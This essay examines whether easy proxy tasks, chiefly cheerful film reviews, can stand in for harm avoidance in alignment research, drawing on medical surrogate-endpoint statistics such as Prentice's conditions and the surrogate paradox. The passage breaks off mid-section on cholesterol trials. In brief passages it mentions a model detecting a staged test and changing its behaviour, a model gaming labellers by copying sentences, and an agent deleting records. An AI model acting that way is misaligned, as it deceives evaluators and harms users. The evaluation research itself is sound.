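# When easy proxy tasks can stand in for harm avoidance in alignment research

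## What proxy tasks are and why researchers use them

AI alignment researchers try to make AI systems act as people intend and to keep them from doing harm. In experiments, they often use a proxy task, which is an easily run and graded substitute for the target harm, the harmful behaviour or consequence they want to prevent. One common proxy task is making a language model write cheerful film reviews. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word, and it writes by repeating such predictions.

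*Adaptive Blockwise Search* (Quamar, Areeb and colleagues, 2025) is a typical case. It introduces alignment as making powerful systems safe and consistent with human values, then tests a new method on three "alignment axes": helpful and harmless answers, positive film reviews, and school mathematics. The method is a form of steering, which guides a finished model as it writes, without retraining it. The model writes in short blocks and drafts several candidates for each, and a scoring program rates them and keeps the best. Quamar and colleagues generate most of the drafts for the opening blocks because they expect the start of a response to determine how the rest will go. For the film reviews, the scoring program is a classifier, a second model that rates how positive a passage is. It has 66 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), about a hundredth as many as the models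 it grades. Steered reviews from Llama 2 7B beat unsteered ones in 89% of comparisons, against 79% for a simpler method that drafts thirty whole reviews and keeps the best.

This is also progress towards models that avoid harm only if interventions (changes to a model or to how it is run) that do better on film reviews also tend to do better on the target harm. There is some reason to expect this here. When a user asks how to hack someone's computer, a model that opens by advising against it will probably go on to refuse, much as a review that opens with praise tends to stay warm. But other harms come late. An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it run commands, send messages or buy things over many steps. It might take forty sensible steps and then delete a company's records, and a method that focuses on the opening would do little to prevent that. Quamar and colleagues themselves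 note that in computer code the last line may matter more than the first.

The direct way to check the assumption is to take many interventions, measure what each one does to the proxy and what it does to the harm, and see whether the two effects go together. A correlation expresses this as a number between −1 and 1, where 1 means that the points lie exactly on a rising line and 0 means that there is no straight-line relation. The square of the correlation, R², gives the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight line based on the other accounts for. If the correlation were 0.7, R² would be 0.49, and gains on film reviews would account for about half of the differences between methods in how much harm they prevent. It is this relation between effects that a decision about a new change needs, as Schultzberg (2026) argues in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*

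### How film reviews became an alignment task

The task goes back to early work by Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. They showed people an excerpt from a book with four possible continuations and asked them to pick the most positive and happy one. They used those choices to train a reward model, which predicts what people will prefer. The researchers then trained the language model to write text that the reward model rates highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from its original way of writing. Five thousand choices were enough for labellers to prefer the trained model's continuations to the original model's 88% of the time.

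Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, dropped the separate reward model and trained the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected texts. They first tested this on generating positive film reviews with GPT-2-large, a small model. A classifier both produced the preferences and graded the results, so the researchers knew the correct goal exactly, which is almost never possible in real applications. This let them plot, across 22 training runs, how much reward each method gained for a given amount of drift from the starting model. An experiment like this tests whether a training method reaches the goal it is given, whether or not that goal has anything to do with harm. The paper makes no claim about harm based on the film reviews.

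Other researchers have since tested their methods on both this task and harmlessness. In *RAIN*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2023) had a model check whether its half-written answer was harmful and go back to try another wording. This raised the share of harmless answers from LLaMA 30B from 82% to 97%. They also tested the method on writing positive film reviews. *An Uncertainty-Driven Adaptive Self-Alignment Framework for Large Language Models* (2025) uses positive sentiment as one of four test tasks, along with harmlessness, helpfulness and truthfulness.

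In the 2019 experiment, Ziegler and colleagues told their labellers to treat sexually explicit or otherwise offensive text as strongly negative, however happy its tone. Their measure of cheerfulness therefore included a little harm avoidance. This became visible by accident when a programming error reversed the goal overnight, and by morning the model was writing only sexually explicit text. Later work has mostly dropped this detail. A classifier trained only on film reviews has not been trained to penalise offensive text, and it may well give a high score to offensive text with a cheerful tone.

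### Reasons for using a proxy

Some harms are too rare to count with a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test prompts with a rule for scoring the answers. AdvBench, a much-cited benchmark, has 520 prompts. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that a model that produces a harmful answer once in 100,000 prompts has a 99.5% chance of getting through 520 of them without a failure. A researcher testing whether an intervention had halved that rate would almost certainly see zero failures both before and after it.

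Other harms are dangerous or unethical to produce. Researchers can't let a model coach real people in self-harm to count the injuries, or give it a working route to a pathogen to see what happens. Some harms are not yet possible, or were not possible for the model in the experiment. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of weapon design, which is within reach of GPT-5 but was beyond GPT-2. GPT-2 has no ability to design weapons that a researcher could suppress, so an experiment on it has to suppress something else.

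The most ordinary reason for using proxy tasks is that they take less time and money. Human grading is slow and noisy. When two of Ziegler and colleagues' labellers looked at the same four continuations, they agreed on the happiest one only 38% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. Summaries of news articles and forum posts, which are harder to judge, took up to 60,000 human choices. He and Maghsudi (2025), in *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models*, stated that their aim was to align models with diverse human values. They trained a 125-million-parameter model to write positive film reviews and repeated the run eight times, on a workstation with one graphics card. A student can do the film-review task in a university office, and this probably explains more of its popularity than any argument about harm does.

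### Four kinds of substitution

Replacing a target harm with a proxy task can involve four different substitutions, and each one can fail without the others.

In the most visible kind of substitution, researchers study an easier behaviour in place of a harder one, such as positive sentiment in place of harmlessness. The two overlap, since insults and threats are usually negative in tone, but a text can have one without the other. A warm, encouraging answer to a question about how to starve oneself is positive but harmful, and a blunt warning about a drug interaction is negative but useful. Experiments covered later test how far sentiment control predicts control of toxic text.

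Researchers also use a small model in place of a large one. Rafailov and colleagues tested models with up to 6 billion parameters and left models "orders of magnitude larger" for future work. A large model may respond differently to the same training, and it can do harmful things that the small one cannot.

Some proxy tasks use a staged setting in place of a real one. Kaur compared the prompts in two harm benchmarks with 9,089 queries that real users had put to chatbots. By one measure of wording similarity, the benchmark prompts resembled one another about three times as closely as they resembled the users' queries. Most of these users were ordinary ones, and the requests of determined attackers could be more like the benchmark prompts. A model may also detect that a staged setting is a test and change its behaviour.

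Finally, researchers may use a score in place of a consequence, such as the rate at which a model refuses dangerous requests in place of the number of injuries prevented. Yu and colleagues come closer to estimating consequences by multiplying the share of requests that a model fails to refuse by how often users make such requests. On one benchmark, Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of self-harm requests. With roughly five such requests in every 10,000 queries, about one query in 100,000 would be a self-harm request that the model does not refuse. This estimate still counts only answers, and the refusal rate cannot show how many people would have acted on them or how many of those people would have found the same information elsewhere.

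A score can be misleading even when humans assign it. In Ziegler and colleagues' summarising experiment, labellers preferred the model's summaries of forum posts to human-written ones 96% of the time, but the model had mostly learned to copy whole sentences from the posts. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that labellers were checking for copying as a quick way to make sure a summary was accurate. They warned that the model's success with labellers did not show that the ratings captured what mattered.

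Sentiment experiments on small models usually make all four substitutions at once. Evidence that one of them is safe, such as a method working as well at 70 billion parameters as at 7 billion, doesn't show that the other three are.

### A ladder of targets

"Harm" also covers very different things, and it helps to keep four of them apart. A single example can run through all four.

1. Text judged harmful. A user asks how to hack someone's personal computer, and the model recommends a keylogger, a program that records every keystroke. Quamar and colleagues print an unsteered answer of just this kind.
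2. Harmful action by an agent. The model has access to tools, writes the keylogger and installs it on the victim's machine.
3. Damage to people. A thief uses the recorded passwords to empty the victim's bank account.
4. Catastrophe. Many agents break into hospitals, banks and power companies at the same time, essential services fail, and people die in large numbers.

Writing cheerful film reviews is below the first rung because a gloomy review hurts nobody. Most of what researchers can measure easily is on the first rung. According to Yu and colleagues, 68% of safety benchmarks consist of single, isolated exchanges with a model, which leave out most of what an agent does.

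Success on one rung does not guarantee success on the next. If any search engine returns the same advice about keyloggers, a model that withholds it may protect nobody. Conversely, an agent can erase a disk with a one-line command that no judge of harmful text would object to. An improvement in a model's text is therefore evidence about its actions only to the extent that someone has measured both. The same holds between actions and damage, and between damage and catastrophe. There are no catastrophes to measure, so claims about that rung always rest on an argument from the lower ones.

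### Choosing a method and declaring a model safe

Researchers use proxy results to choose between methods, and they or their employers also use them to declare a particular model safe enough to release. *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) describes a shift from the first use to the second. Benchmarks such as ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, began as a way to compare techniques, and the techniques that scored best tended to produce better models elsewhere too. Developers and regulators now treat benchmark scores as facts about how a given model will perform in the world, often without evidence that the scores support such conclusions.

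A proxy can help a researcher choose between two methods even if it is badly calibrated, as long as it ranks them correctly. If a film-review score overstated every method's benefit threefold, the best method would still come first. A mistake at this stage also does little harm, because later tests can catch it before anyone relies on the method.

Declaring a model safe requires an estimate of how much harm remains under the conditions in which people will use it, and a reason to think that amount is tolerable. A harm benchmark provides only a weak estimate, and a sentiment score provides none. Kaur calculates that zero harmful answers to 520 prompts shows with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below 0.57%. At that rate, a service that handled a million similar requests would produce about 5,700 harmful answers. A model with a true rate of one in a thousand would give no harmful answers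 on the same test 59% of the time.

Declaring a model safe is harder than comparing two methods mainly because it requires a stronger assumption about how test prompts relate to real use. Kaur shows that without such an assumption, a clean test result places no limit on harm in real use. A comparison needs only the weaker assumption that the method that does better in the test also does better outside it. Declaring a model safe doesn't always take more prompts, and when harm is fairly common, it takes fewer. Kaur finds that telling a harm rate of 1% from one of 0.5% takes about 3,700 prompts for each model. But if a model must answer 299 prompts without harm to be declared safe, one with a 1% harm rate will pass by luck no more than one time in twenty.

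*Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) argues against regulating AI by benchmark. It argues that crash tests work for cars because engineers understand how the tests relate to real crashes, and that nobody has that understanding for language models. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026), which compares five safety benchmarks, adds that scores depend on how the tester runs the test as well as on the model. The first paper's argument may go too far, since Kaur's figures show that a modest benchmark can be strong evidence about common harms of the kind it contains, but the argument is hard to rebut for rare and severe harms.

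### The medical counterpart

Medicine has dealt with the same problem for decades in randomised trials, which assign patients by chance to a new drug or a comparison treatment. Patients care about the clinical outcome, meaning how they feel, how they function and whether they survive. A surrogate endpoint is a measurement, such as blood pressure or cholesterol, that replaces this outcome in the trial. The United States Food and Drug Administration (FDA) stresses that a surrogate endpoint is expected to predict the clinical benefit but does not measure it. According to *SurroPilot* (2026), surrogates are most useful where the real outcome is rare, delayed or costly to observe. The FDA's *Biomarkers and Surrogate Endpoints* reports that 45% of new drugs approved from 2010 to 2012 were approved on the basis of a surrogate endpoint. AI researchers use proxy tasks for similar reasons. In their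 case, the intervention corresponds to the drug, the score on the proxy task to the cholesterol reading, and the target harm to a heart attack. The FDA calls a surrogate endpoint validated only after clinical trials have shown that it predicts clinical benefit, and statisticians have worked extensively on what such trials must show.

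## Statistical criteria for trusting a surrogate endpoint

Doctors can learn about a drug's effect on deaths from a trial that measures just blood pressure only if the drug's effect on blood pressure carries information about its effect on deaths. Statisticians have stated this requirement in several ways, most of which start from a definition by the biostatistician Ross Prentice. Earlier writers had mostly wanted a surrogate to correlate well with the outcome and to make biological sense. In *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, Prentice (1989) proposed the stricter requirement that a test of whether treatments differ in their effect on the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether they differ in their effect on the outcome.

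### Prentice's conditions

Let T stand for the treatment, S for the surrogate and Y for the clinical outcome. Buyse and Molenberghs (1998), in *Criteria for the Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Randomized Experiments*, break Prentice's approach down into four conditions:

1. T changes S.
2. T changes Y.
3. S is associated with Y.
4. Among patients with the same value of S, Y does not depend on T. In symbols, P(Y | S, T) = P(Y | S).

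The fourth condition does most of the work. The chance of an outcome under a given treatment is an average over the possible values of S:

P(Y | T) = Σ P(Y | S = s, T) × P(S = s | T)

If the fourth condition holds, P(Y | S = s, T) is the same for every treatment. The treatment can then change the distribution of Y only by changing how common each value of S is, so a treatment that doesn't change the distribution of S doesn't change the distribution of Y either.

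The reverse inference, from a change in S to a change in Y, requires one more assumption. Buyse and Molenberghs show why with an invented surrogate that has three levels, at which the risk of the outcome is 20%, 50% and 80%. In one arm, 10% of patients are at the lowest level, 60% at the middle and 30% at the highest. In the other arm, the shares are 30%, 20% and 50%. The treatment has changed S, but the overall risk is 56% in both arms because the shifts to the two extremes cancel out. This cannot happen when the surrogate has only two values. Prentice excludes such cases with an assumption that he regards as usually harmless but says researchers have to justify.

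Under Prentice's definition, a surrogate is valid only for the treatments being compared. How much people smoke could replace lung cancer as the outcome measured in a trial of anti-smoking classes, but it would be useless in a trial of a pill meant to prevent lung cancer, because the pill would not work by changing how much people smoke.

### Why the fourth condition is hard to establish

Prentice's example is breast cancer screening. Deaths take years to accumulate, so researchers wanted to count diagnoses of advanced cancer instead. For the fourth condition to hold, the definition of "advanced" has to be broad enough that cancers outside it carry almost no risk of death. Otherwise, screening could save lives among women who are counted as healthy. But the definition also has to be narrow enough that women with advanced cancer have the same risk of death whether or not they were screened.

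A treatment can also affect the outcome by a route that bypasses the surrogate. A cancer drug may shrink tumours and still kill patients through its toxicity, so that treated patients die more often than untreated patients whose tumours shrank just as much.

Hidden common causes of S and Y are a less obvious problem. Suppose general fitness improves both the surrogate and survival, and the treatment improves the surrogate in many unfit patients. The untreated patients with good readings are then mostly fit, while the treated patients with good readings include many unfit ones. Survival will therefore differ between the two groups at the same value of S, even if the treatment works entirely through S. Randomisation does not prevent this, because it balances the arms as a whole, not the subsets of patients who reach a given value of S. According to *On the role of surrogates in the efficient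 estimation of treatment effects* (2020), direct effects and hidden common causes often undermine the condition even in perfect randomised trials.

Finally, the fourth condition requires that the treatment have no effect on the outcome after adjustment for the surrogate, and a trial can't prove that an effect is exactly zero. Buyse and Molenberghs illustrate this with a trial of interferon in 190 patients who were losing their sight. The surrogate was losing at least two lines on an eye chart by six months, and the outcome was losing at least three lines by one year. Interferon was harmful, roughly doubling the odds of both. After adjustment for the surrogate, the odds ratio for the outcome fell from 1.93 to 1.44, which was no longer statistically distinguishable from 1, the value for no effect. The surrogate passes if a nonsignificant result is enough, but a trial this small could easily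 miss a real remaining effect, so the result is weak evidence that none remains.

### The proportion of the effect explained

Freedman, Graubard and Schatzkin (1992), in *Statistical Validation of Intermediate Endpoints for Chronic Diseases*, suggested estimating how much of the treatment effect the surrogate accounts for. They calculate the effect on the outcome twice, once without adjusting for the surrogate and once with adjustment:

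proportion explained = 1 − (adjusted effect ÷ unadjusted effect)

If the fourth condition holds, the adjusted effect is zero and the proportion is 1. Their example is a trial of a cholesterol-lowering drug in 3,806 men. Heart attacks or deaths from heart disease occurred in 8.8% of the men on placebo and 6.9% of those on the drug. In their statistical model, the effect was −0.261 before adjustment for cholesterol and −0.131 after it, so cholesterol explained about half of the benefit. However, the 95% confidence interval for this proportion ran from 7% to 591%.

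The interval is so wide because the formula divides by the treatment's effect on the outcome, and that effect was only about twice its standard error, the usual measure of its uncertainty. Freedman and colleagues calculate that even if a surrogate truly explained the whole effect, researchers would have only a 39% chance of showing that it explains at least half, given an effect twice its standard error in a trial otherwise like the cholesterol trial. With an effect four times its standard error, that chance rises to 92%, but the chance of showing that the surrogate explains at least three quarters is still only 25%. Buyse and Molenberghs point out that there is little need for a surrogate when a trial's result is much stronger than that.

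Buyse and Molenberghs also object that the proportion isn't a true proportion, since it can fall below 0 or rise above 1, and that it mixes two separate quantities. For outcomes measured on a continuous scale, it equals the association between the surrogate S and the outcome Y among patients on the same treatment, divided by the ratio of the treatment's effect on Y to its effect on S. A value of 0.5 could therefore mean that S tracks Y perfectly in each patient but the treatment affects Y twice as strongly as S, or that S tracks Y only moderately and the treatment affects both equally. They recommend reporting the two quantities separately.

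### Comparing effects across many trials

A single trial yields one effect on the surrogate and one on the outcome. This provides almost no evidence of how the two effects are related, because one can always choose a conversion rate that makes them match. *Learning plug-in surrogate endpoints for randomized experiments* (Margueritte, Krijthe and colleagues, 2026) shows formally that, under mild assumptions, any variable the treatment affects can be rescaled until its average effect equals the effect on the outcome.

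Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues (2000), in *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments*, combined data from many trials and separated two levels of surrogacy. Individual-level surrogacy is how closely a patient's surrogate tracks that patient's outcome within a trial, after adjusting for treatment. Trial-level surrogacy is how closely the size of a treatment's effect on the surrogate tracks the size of its effect on the outcome across trials.

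A surrogate can perform well at the individual level even when its trial-level value is unknown. Buyse and Molenberghs analysed the eye trial using the number of letters each patient could read, and found a correlation of 0.75 between the six-month and one-year results, with a confidence interval from 0.69 to 0.82. The ratio of the treatment's effects at those two times was 1.45, but its interval ran from −0.48 to 3.39, so the effects might not even have had the same sign. The correlation was estimated from 190 patients, and the ratio from only one comparison of treatments. A doctor could therefore use the surrogate with some confidence to forecast one patient's eyesight, but it would not be a sound basis for a regulator's judgement of a new drug.

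In its simpler form, the calculation for the trial level has two stages. The analyst first estimates, for each trial, the treatment's effect on the surrogate (α) and its effect on the outcome (β). The analyst then fits a straight line that predicts β from α across the trials. The trial-level R² is the R² of this line:

trial-level R² = 1 − (variation of β around the line ÷ total variation of β)

Six invented trials of blood-pressure drugs show how this works.

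| Trial | Fall in blood pressure (α) | Deaths prevented per 1,000 patients (β) | Prediction from the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 6 | 5 |
| D | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| E | 5 | 11 | 9 |
| F | 6 | 10 | 11 |

The best-fitting line is β = 2α − 1. The squared gaps between the actual and predicted numbers of deaths prevented add up to 12. The squared gaps between the actual numbers and their average of 6 add up to 82. The trial-level R² is therefore 1 − 12/82, or about 0.85.

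A regulator still needs to know what to conclude about a new drug. Burzykowski and Buyse (2006), in *Surrogate threshold effect*, proposed a more practical measure, the smallest effect on the surrogate that lets one predict a real benefit on the outcome. In the example, the line predicts some benefit from any fall in blood pressure of more than half a point, but this prediction is uncertain because there are only six trials and they scatter around the line. For a drug that lowers blood pressure by 2 points, the line predicts 3 deaths prevented per 1,000 patients, with a 95% prediction interval from 2.5 extra deaths to 8.5 deaths prevented. The surrogate threshold effect is about 3.1 points, because the whole interval lies on the side of benefit only for larger falls. A drug that lowers blood pressure by 5 points is well above this threshold, with an interval from 3.5 to 14.5 deaths prevented.

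The example treats the effects in each trial as exactly known. Real trials only estimate them, and the errors can make a surrogate look better or worse than it is. *Evaluation of Individual and Trial Level Association Metrics* (2026) measures the effect of these errors by simulating trials with a yes-or-no surrogate and an outcome that patients reach after varying lengths of time. When the true trial-level association was 0.95 and the individual-level association was also strong enough, the validation procedure correctly gave the surrogate full validation in 75% of simulations. It also gave full validation in 28% of simulations when the true trial-level association was 0.65, and in about 5% when it was 0.3. Almost all surrogates qualified for a second, more lenient grade of approval.

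Analysts also have to decide which trials to analyse together. Drugs that lower blood pressure by the same amount may prevent different numbers of deaths if they work in different ways. *A Bayesian hierarchical meta-analytic method for modelling surrogate relationships* (2019) allows the relation between surrogate and final outcome to vary between classes of treatment. Analysing each class separately avoids mixing unlike drugs, but it leaves fewer trials for estimating each relation.

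There is no agreed R² above which a surrogate counts as valid. In their review of the field, *Informed decision‐making*, Weir and Taylor (2022) note that some bodies have set cut-offs, and they expect the right level to depend on context too. They also quote the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which advises the British health service on treatments, as saying that patient-level association alone is not sufficient.

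### Principal surrogacy

Prentice's fourth condition compares treated and untreated patients who have the same value of the surrogate S, but these may be different kinds of people. In 2002 the statisticians Constantine Frangakis and Donald Rubin proposed a comparison that avoids this problem. Each patient has two potential values of S, one with treatment and one without, and they group patients by this pair. Treatment cannot change which group a patient belongs to, so comparing treated and untreated patients within a group is as fair as comparing them within an age band.

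S is a principal surrogate if the treatment has no effect on the outcome Y among patients whose surrogate it would leave unchanged. Weir and Taylor call the underlying requirement causal necessity: the treatment can affect Y only where it has affected S. Prentice's conditions don't include this causal claim. They can hold in the data even when the treatment helps some patients and harms others whose surrogate it did not change, as long as the two effects balance.

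In practice, nobody can see both potential values for the same patient. When a treated patient has a good reading, the record doesn't show whether it would have been good or bad without treatment, so analysts have to rely on assumptions. Principal surrogacy also doesn't guarantee useful predictions. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2016) cites examples by Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim of a principal surrogate that is useless as a predictor, and of a reliable predictor that is not a principal surrogate.

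### The surrogate paradox

In the worst failure, a treatment improves a surrogate that is associated with better outcomes, yet makes outcomes worse. Chen, Geng and Jia (2007) named this the surrogate paradox in *Criteria for surrogate end points* and showed that it can occur even when a surrogate meets the standard definitions, including the strict one that the treatment affects the outcome only through the surrogate.

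It takes only three groups of patients to produce it. In this example S = 1 is the better-looking value.

| Group | Share of patients | S: untreated → treated | Outcome: untreated → treated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movers | 30% | 0 → 1 | good → bad |
| Always high | 35% | 1 → 1 | good → good |
| Always low | 35% | 0 → 0 | bad → bad |

In the untreated arm, all patients with S = 1 have a good outcome, compared with 46% of those with S = 0. In the treated arm, 54% of patients with S = 1 have a good outcome, compared with none of those with S = 0. Patients with S = 1 therefore do better in both arms. The treatment raises the share of patients with S = 1 from 35% to 65% and has no effect on patients whose S it does not change, yet the share of patients with good outcomes falls from 65% to 35%.

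The association between S and good outcomes comes from the 70% of patients whom the treatment doesn't affect. The treatment affects only the other 30%, and for them a high S is harmful. S also passes the test for a principal surrogate, because the treatment doesn't change outcomes for patients whose S it doesn't change. It fails Prentice's fourth condition, since patients with S = 1 do much worse in the treated arm than in the untreated one. But researchers who recorded only S would conclude that the treatment had succeeded. To discover that S fails the condition, they would have to record outcomes under the treatment, and those outcomes would already show the harm directly.

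The paradox can also arise when a high S harms nobody. Yin and colleagues describe an example from Chen, Geng and Jia, modelled on drugs for irregular heartbeat. In 70% of patients, the treatment raises the chance of a good surrogate from 2% to 99%, but their outcomes hardly depend on the surrogate. In the other 30%, it lowers the chance of a good surrogate from 98% to 79%, and for these patients a good surrogate raises the chance of a good outcome from 0% to 98%. On average, the treatment raises the chance of a good surrogate by 62 percentage points, and a good surrogate raises the chance of a good outcome by 30 points. The treatment still lowers the chance of a good outcome by 5 points, because it worsens the surrogate in the patients whose outcomes depend on it most.

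A harmful side effect can produce the same result more simply. Suppose a drug prevents 10 deaths per 1,000 patients by lowering blood pressure but causes 15 by damaging the liver. Blood pressure improves, but five more patients per 1,000 die. Researchers can look for this kind of harm by monitoring the liver and other organs. This monitoring would find nothing in the three-group example, because the harm there comes through the surrogate itself. Researchers would have to learn which patients' surrogates the treatment changes and how the change affects those patients.

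### Conditions that exclude the paradox

Several sets of conditions are enough to rule out the paradox. Ma, Yin and colleagues (2017), in *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox*, set out one from Tyler VanderWeele (2013). It requires three things to hold among patients who are alike in every common cause of S and Y:

- for a given value of S, the treatment does not make the expected outcome worse;
- under a given treatment, a better S does not make the expected outcome worse;
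- the treatment does not make good values of S less likely.

The drug that damages the liver violates the requirement about a given value of S. The three-group example violates the requirement about a better S, because a high S harms the movers. The heartbeat example violates the requirement that treatment not make good values less likely, because the treatment worsens the surrogate in 30% of patients. The paradox cannot occur if all three requirements hold, but it doesn't always occur when one is violated.

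Data alone cannot confirm these conditions when some common causes are unmeasured. VanderWeele also turned the conditions into questions for expert judgement, which *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* recommends to researchers choosing a surrogate. Experts consider whether the treatment could harm the outcome directly, whether the link between surrogate and outcome could come from a common cause, and whether the treatment could change the surrogate in different people from those in whom the surrogate affects the outcome. Answering "probably not" to all three gives some confidence in the surrogate, but the answers depend on what the experts know about the disease.

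Yin and colleagues looked for a condition that uses only measurable quantities. They consider a surrogate and an outcome that each have two values, and first assume that the treatment acts only through the surrogate. Knowing that a good surrogate improves the outcome on average is not enough. The average causal effect of S on Y has to exceed a threshold, which is the smaller of these two sums:

- twice the share of untreated patients with S = 1 and a good outcome, plus the share of untreated patients with S = 0 and a bad outcome;
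- the share of treated patients with S = 0, plus the share of untreated patients with S = 1 and a good outcome.

In the three-group example the sums are 1.05 and 0.70, so the threshold is 0.70. If S = 1 would always bring a good outcome and S = 0 a bad one in the two groups that the treatment doesn't affect, the average effect of S on Y is 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40. This is well above zero but below the threshold, so the paradox is still possible. By the same formulas, the worst possible treatment effect is 0.40 − 0.70 = −0.30, which equals the fall in good outcomes in the example.

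The condition is close to the best that such data allow. When it fails, the paradox occurs in some population that fits the same data. The condition does not require outcomes under the new treatment, so it is useful for a trial that records only the surrogate. But it does require knowing the average causal effect of S on Y, which is difficult when researchers can't set S directly. For example, a correlation between blood pressure and deaths does not establish how much changing blood pressure would change deaths.

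A treatment that helps on average may still harm some patients, and an analysis of averages would not reveal that harm. Ma and colleagues construct a case in which the treatment never worsens anyone's surrogate, a better surrogate never worsens anyone's outcome, and Prentice's fourth condition holds. The treatment raises the overall share of good outcomes by three percentage points, but it turns a good outcome into a bad one for 23.5% of patients.

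### Moving a surrogate to new patients

Researchers usually validate a surrogate in earlier studies and then rely on it in a new one. Hsiao, Tian and Parast (2025), in *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox*, point out that conditions checked in the earlier studies protect the new one only if the relation between surrogate and outcome stays exactly the same, which they consider unlikely. They therefore ask how much the relation would have to change before the new treatment did harm.

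Hsiao and colleagues start with two curves from the old study, one for treated and one for untreated patients, that give the average outcome at each value of the surrogate. They generate many altered versions of these curves and combine each with the surrogate values from the new study to get a range of possible effects on the unmeasured outcome. They call the share of these effects that are harmful the "resilience probability", so a high value is a warning, despite the name. If only drastic changes to the curves produce harm, the conclusion is fairly safe. Analysts still have to decide which changes are plausible, and they can't check this against the new study, because it didn't measure the outcome.

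Several old studies together provide some evidence about how much the relation varies. Hsiao and Parast (2026), in *A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience*, use the differences between completed studies to estimate the probability of the paradox in a new one. Earlier methods estimated this probability by assuming that treatment effects across trials follow a normal distribution. A similar calculation for the six blood-pressure trials gives a roughly one-in-ten chance that a drug that lowers blood pressure by 2 points will increase deaths. This estimate assumes that the new drug is like the other six.

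*A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the use of a surrogate in a population with a different mix of patients, for example an older one. Its method rescores the surrogate to predict individual treatment effects as well as possible in the worst case that the data allow. If the data are compatible with the surrogate predicting effects in the wrong direction, the score shrinks towards zero, which amounts to advice not to use the surrogate. The method adjusts for differences in recorded characteristics such as age, but it assumes that patients who share those characteristics would respond the same way in both populations, so it offers no protection if their responses differ.

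### What data can check

Margueritte and colleagues note that most surrogacy criteria involve quantities that researchers could not determine even with unlimited randomised trials, because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without treatment. The criteria therefore differ in how much researchers have to assume.

| Criterion | What data can show | What researchers must assume |
|---|---|---|
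| Prentice's conditions 1 to 3 | One large trial that records S and Y can support all three | The same holds for the next treatment |
| Prentice's condition 4 | A trial can refute it, or show that any remaining effect is small | The remaining effect is zero, and stays so in new trials |
| Trial-level R² and surrogate threshold effect | Many trials that record S and Y can estimate both | The new treatment resembles the earlier ones |
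| Principal surrogacy | Very little directly, since each patient shows only one value of S | How the two potential values of S are related |
| VanderWeele's conditions | Trials can check them among patients alike in measured characteristics | No important common cause is missing |
| Yin and colleagues' threshold | Trial data supply the threshold | The average causal effect of S on Y, and how far the treatment bypasses S |

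Trial-level surrogacy needs the most data, but it directly tests whether treatments' effects on the surrogate predict their effects on the true outcome, which is what a decision about a new treatment depends on. It also requires no theory of how the treatments work. That makes it a natural starting point for AI researchers, who can often test many interventions on one model but rarely know how each one works.

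Collecting a few real outcomes in the new setting can replace some of the assumptions. *Artificial intelligence surrogates for treatment effect estimation with before-and-after data* (Dean, Neufeld and colleagues, 2026) studies surrogates that are themselves the predictions of an AI model, such as a forecast of heart failure from a recording of the heart's electrical activity. The model learns from untreated patients, and researchers then compare its forecasts for other patients before and after treatment. They can test whether the new recordings resemble those the model learned from and whether a single recording is enough for a forecast, but testing whether the treatment has changed what a recording implies about the heart requires outcomes for treated patients. If researchers follow even a small number of treated patients to the real outcome, they can measure how far off the forecasts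 are and correct the estimated effect for everyone else.

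## Drug trials in which surrogates failed or held

### Suppressing irregular heartbeats

Many people who survive a heart attack have extra beats that start in the lower chambers of the heart, and these people are more likely than other survivors to die suddenly. Doctors prescribed drugs that suppress the extra beats, hoping to prevent deaths. According to *Biomarkers and surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (Fleming and Powers, 2012), more than 250,000 Americans a year received two of these drugs, encainide and flecainide, before a large trial measured their effect on survival.

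That trial was the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST). Doctors first tried the drugs on 2,309 patients and randomised only the 1,727 whose extra beats a drug had suppressed (CAST Investigators, 1989, *Preliminary report*). After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died (7.7%), compared with 22 of the 725 on placebo (3.0%). The investigators stopped that part of the trial.

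Every patient's extra beats had responded to the drugs before the comparison began, so a lack of response can't explain the deaths. Fainting and other nonfatal problems were about equally common in both arms, so watching for them would not have helped much. Most of the extra deaths came from irregular heart rhythms, which the drugs were supposed to prevent. Fleming and Powers attribute the deaths to effects of the drugs that a count of extra beats does not capture, but the trial investigators could not establish the mechanism.

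*Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* (2026) argues that doctors then overcorrected by applying the CAST result too broadly. All the patients in CAST had had a heart attack within the previous two years, yet the finding has discouraged the use of flecainide in people with quite different heart diseases. A surrogate's failure in one group of patients, like its success, may not carry over to another.

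### Cholesterol in three trials

Statins lower low-density lipoprotein (LDL) cholesterol, which builds up in artery walls. The Scandinavian Simvastatin Survival Study (4S), published in 1994, gave the statin simvastatin or a placebo to 4,444 people with heart disease and raised cholesterol. Over a median of 5.4 years, 256 people died on placebo and 182 on simvastatin, a 30% lower risk. The difference was in deaths from coronary heart disease, with 189 on placebo and 111 on simvastatin. Deaths unrelated to the heart and blood vessels were about equal, as one would expect if the drug worked by lowering cholesterol and did no serious harm.

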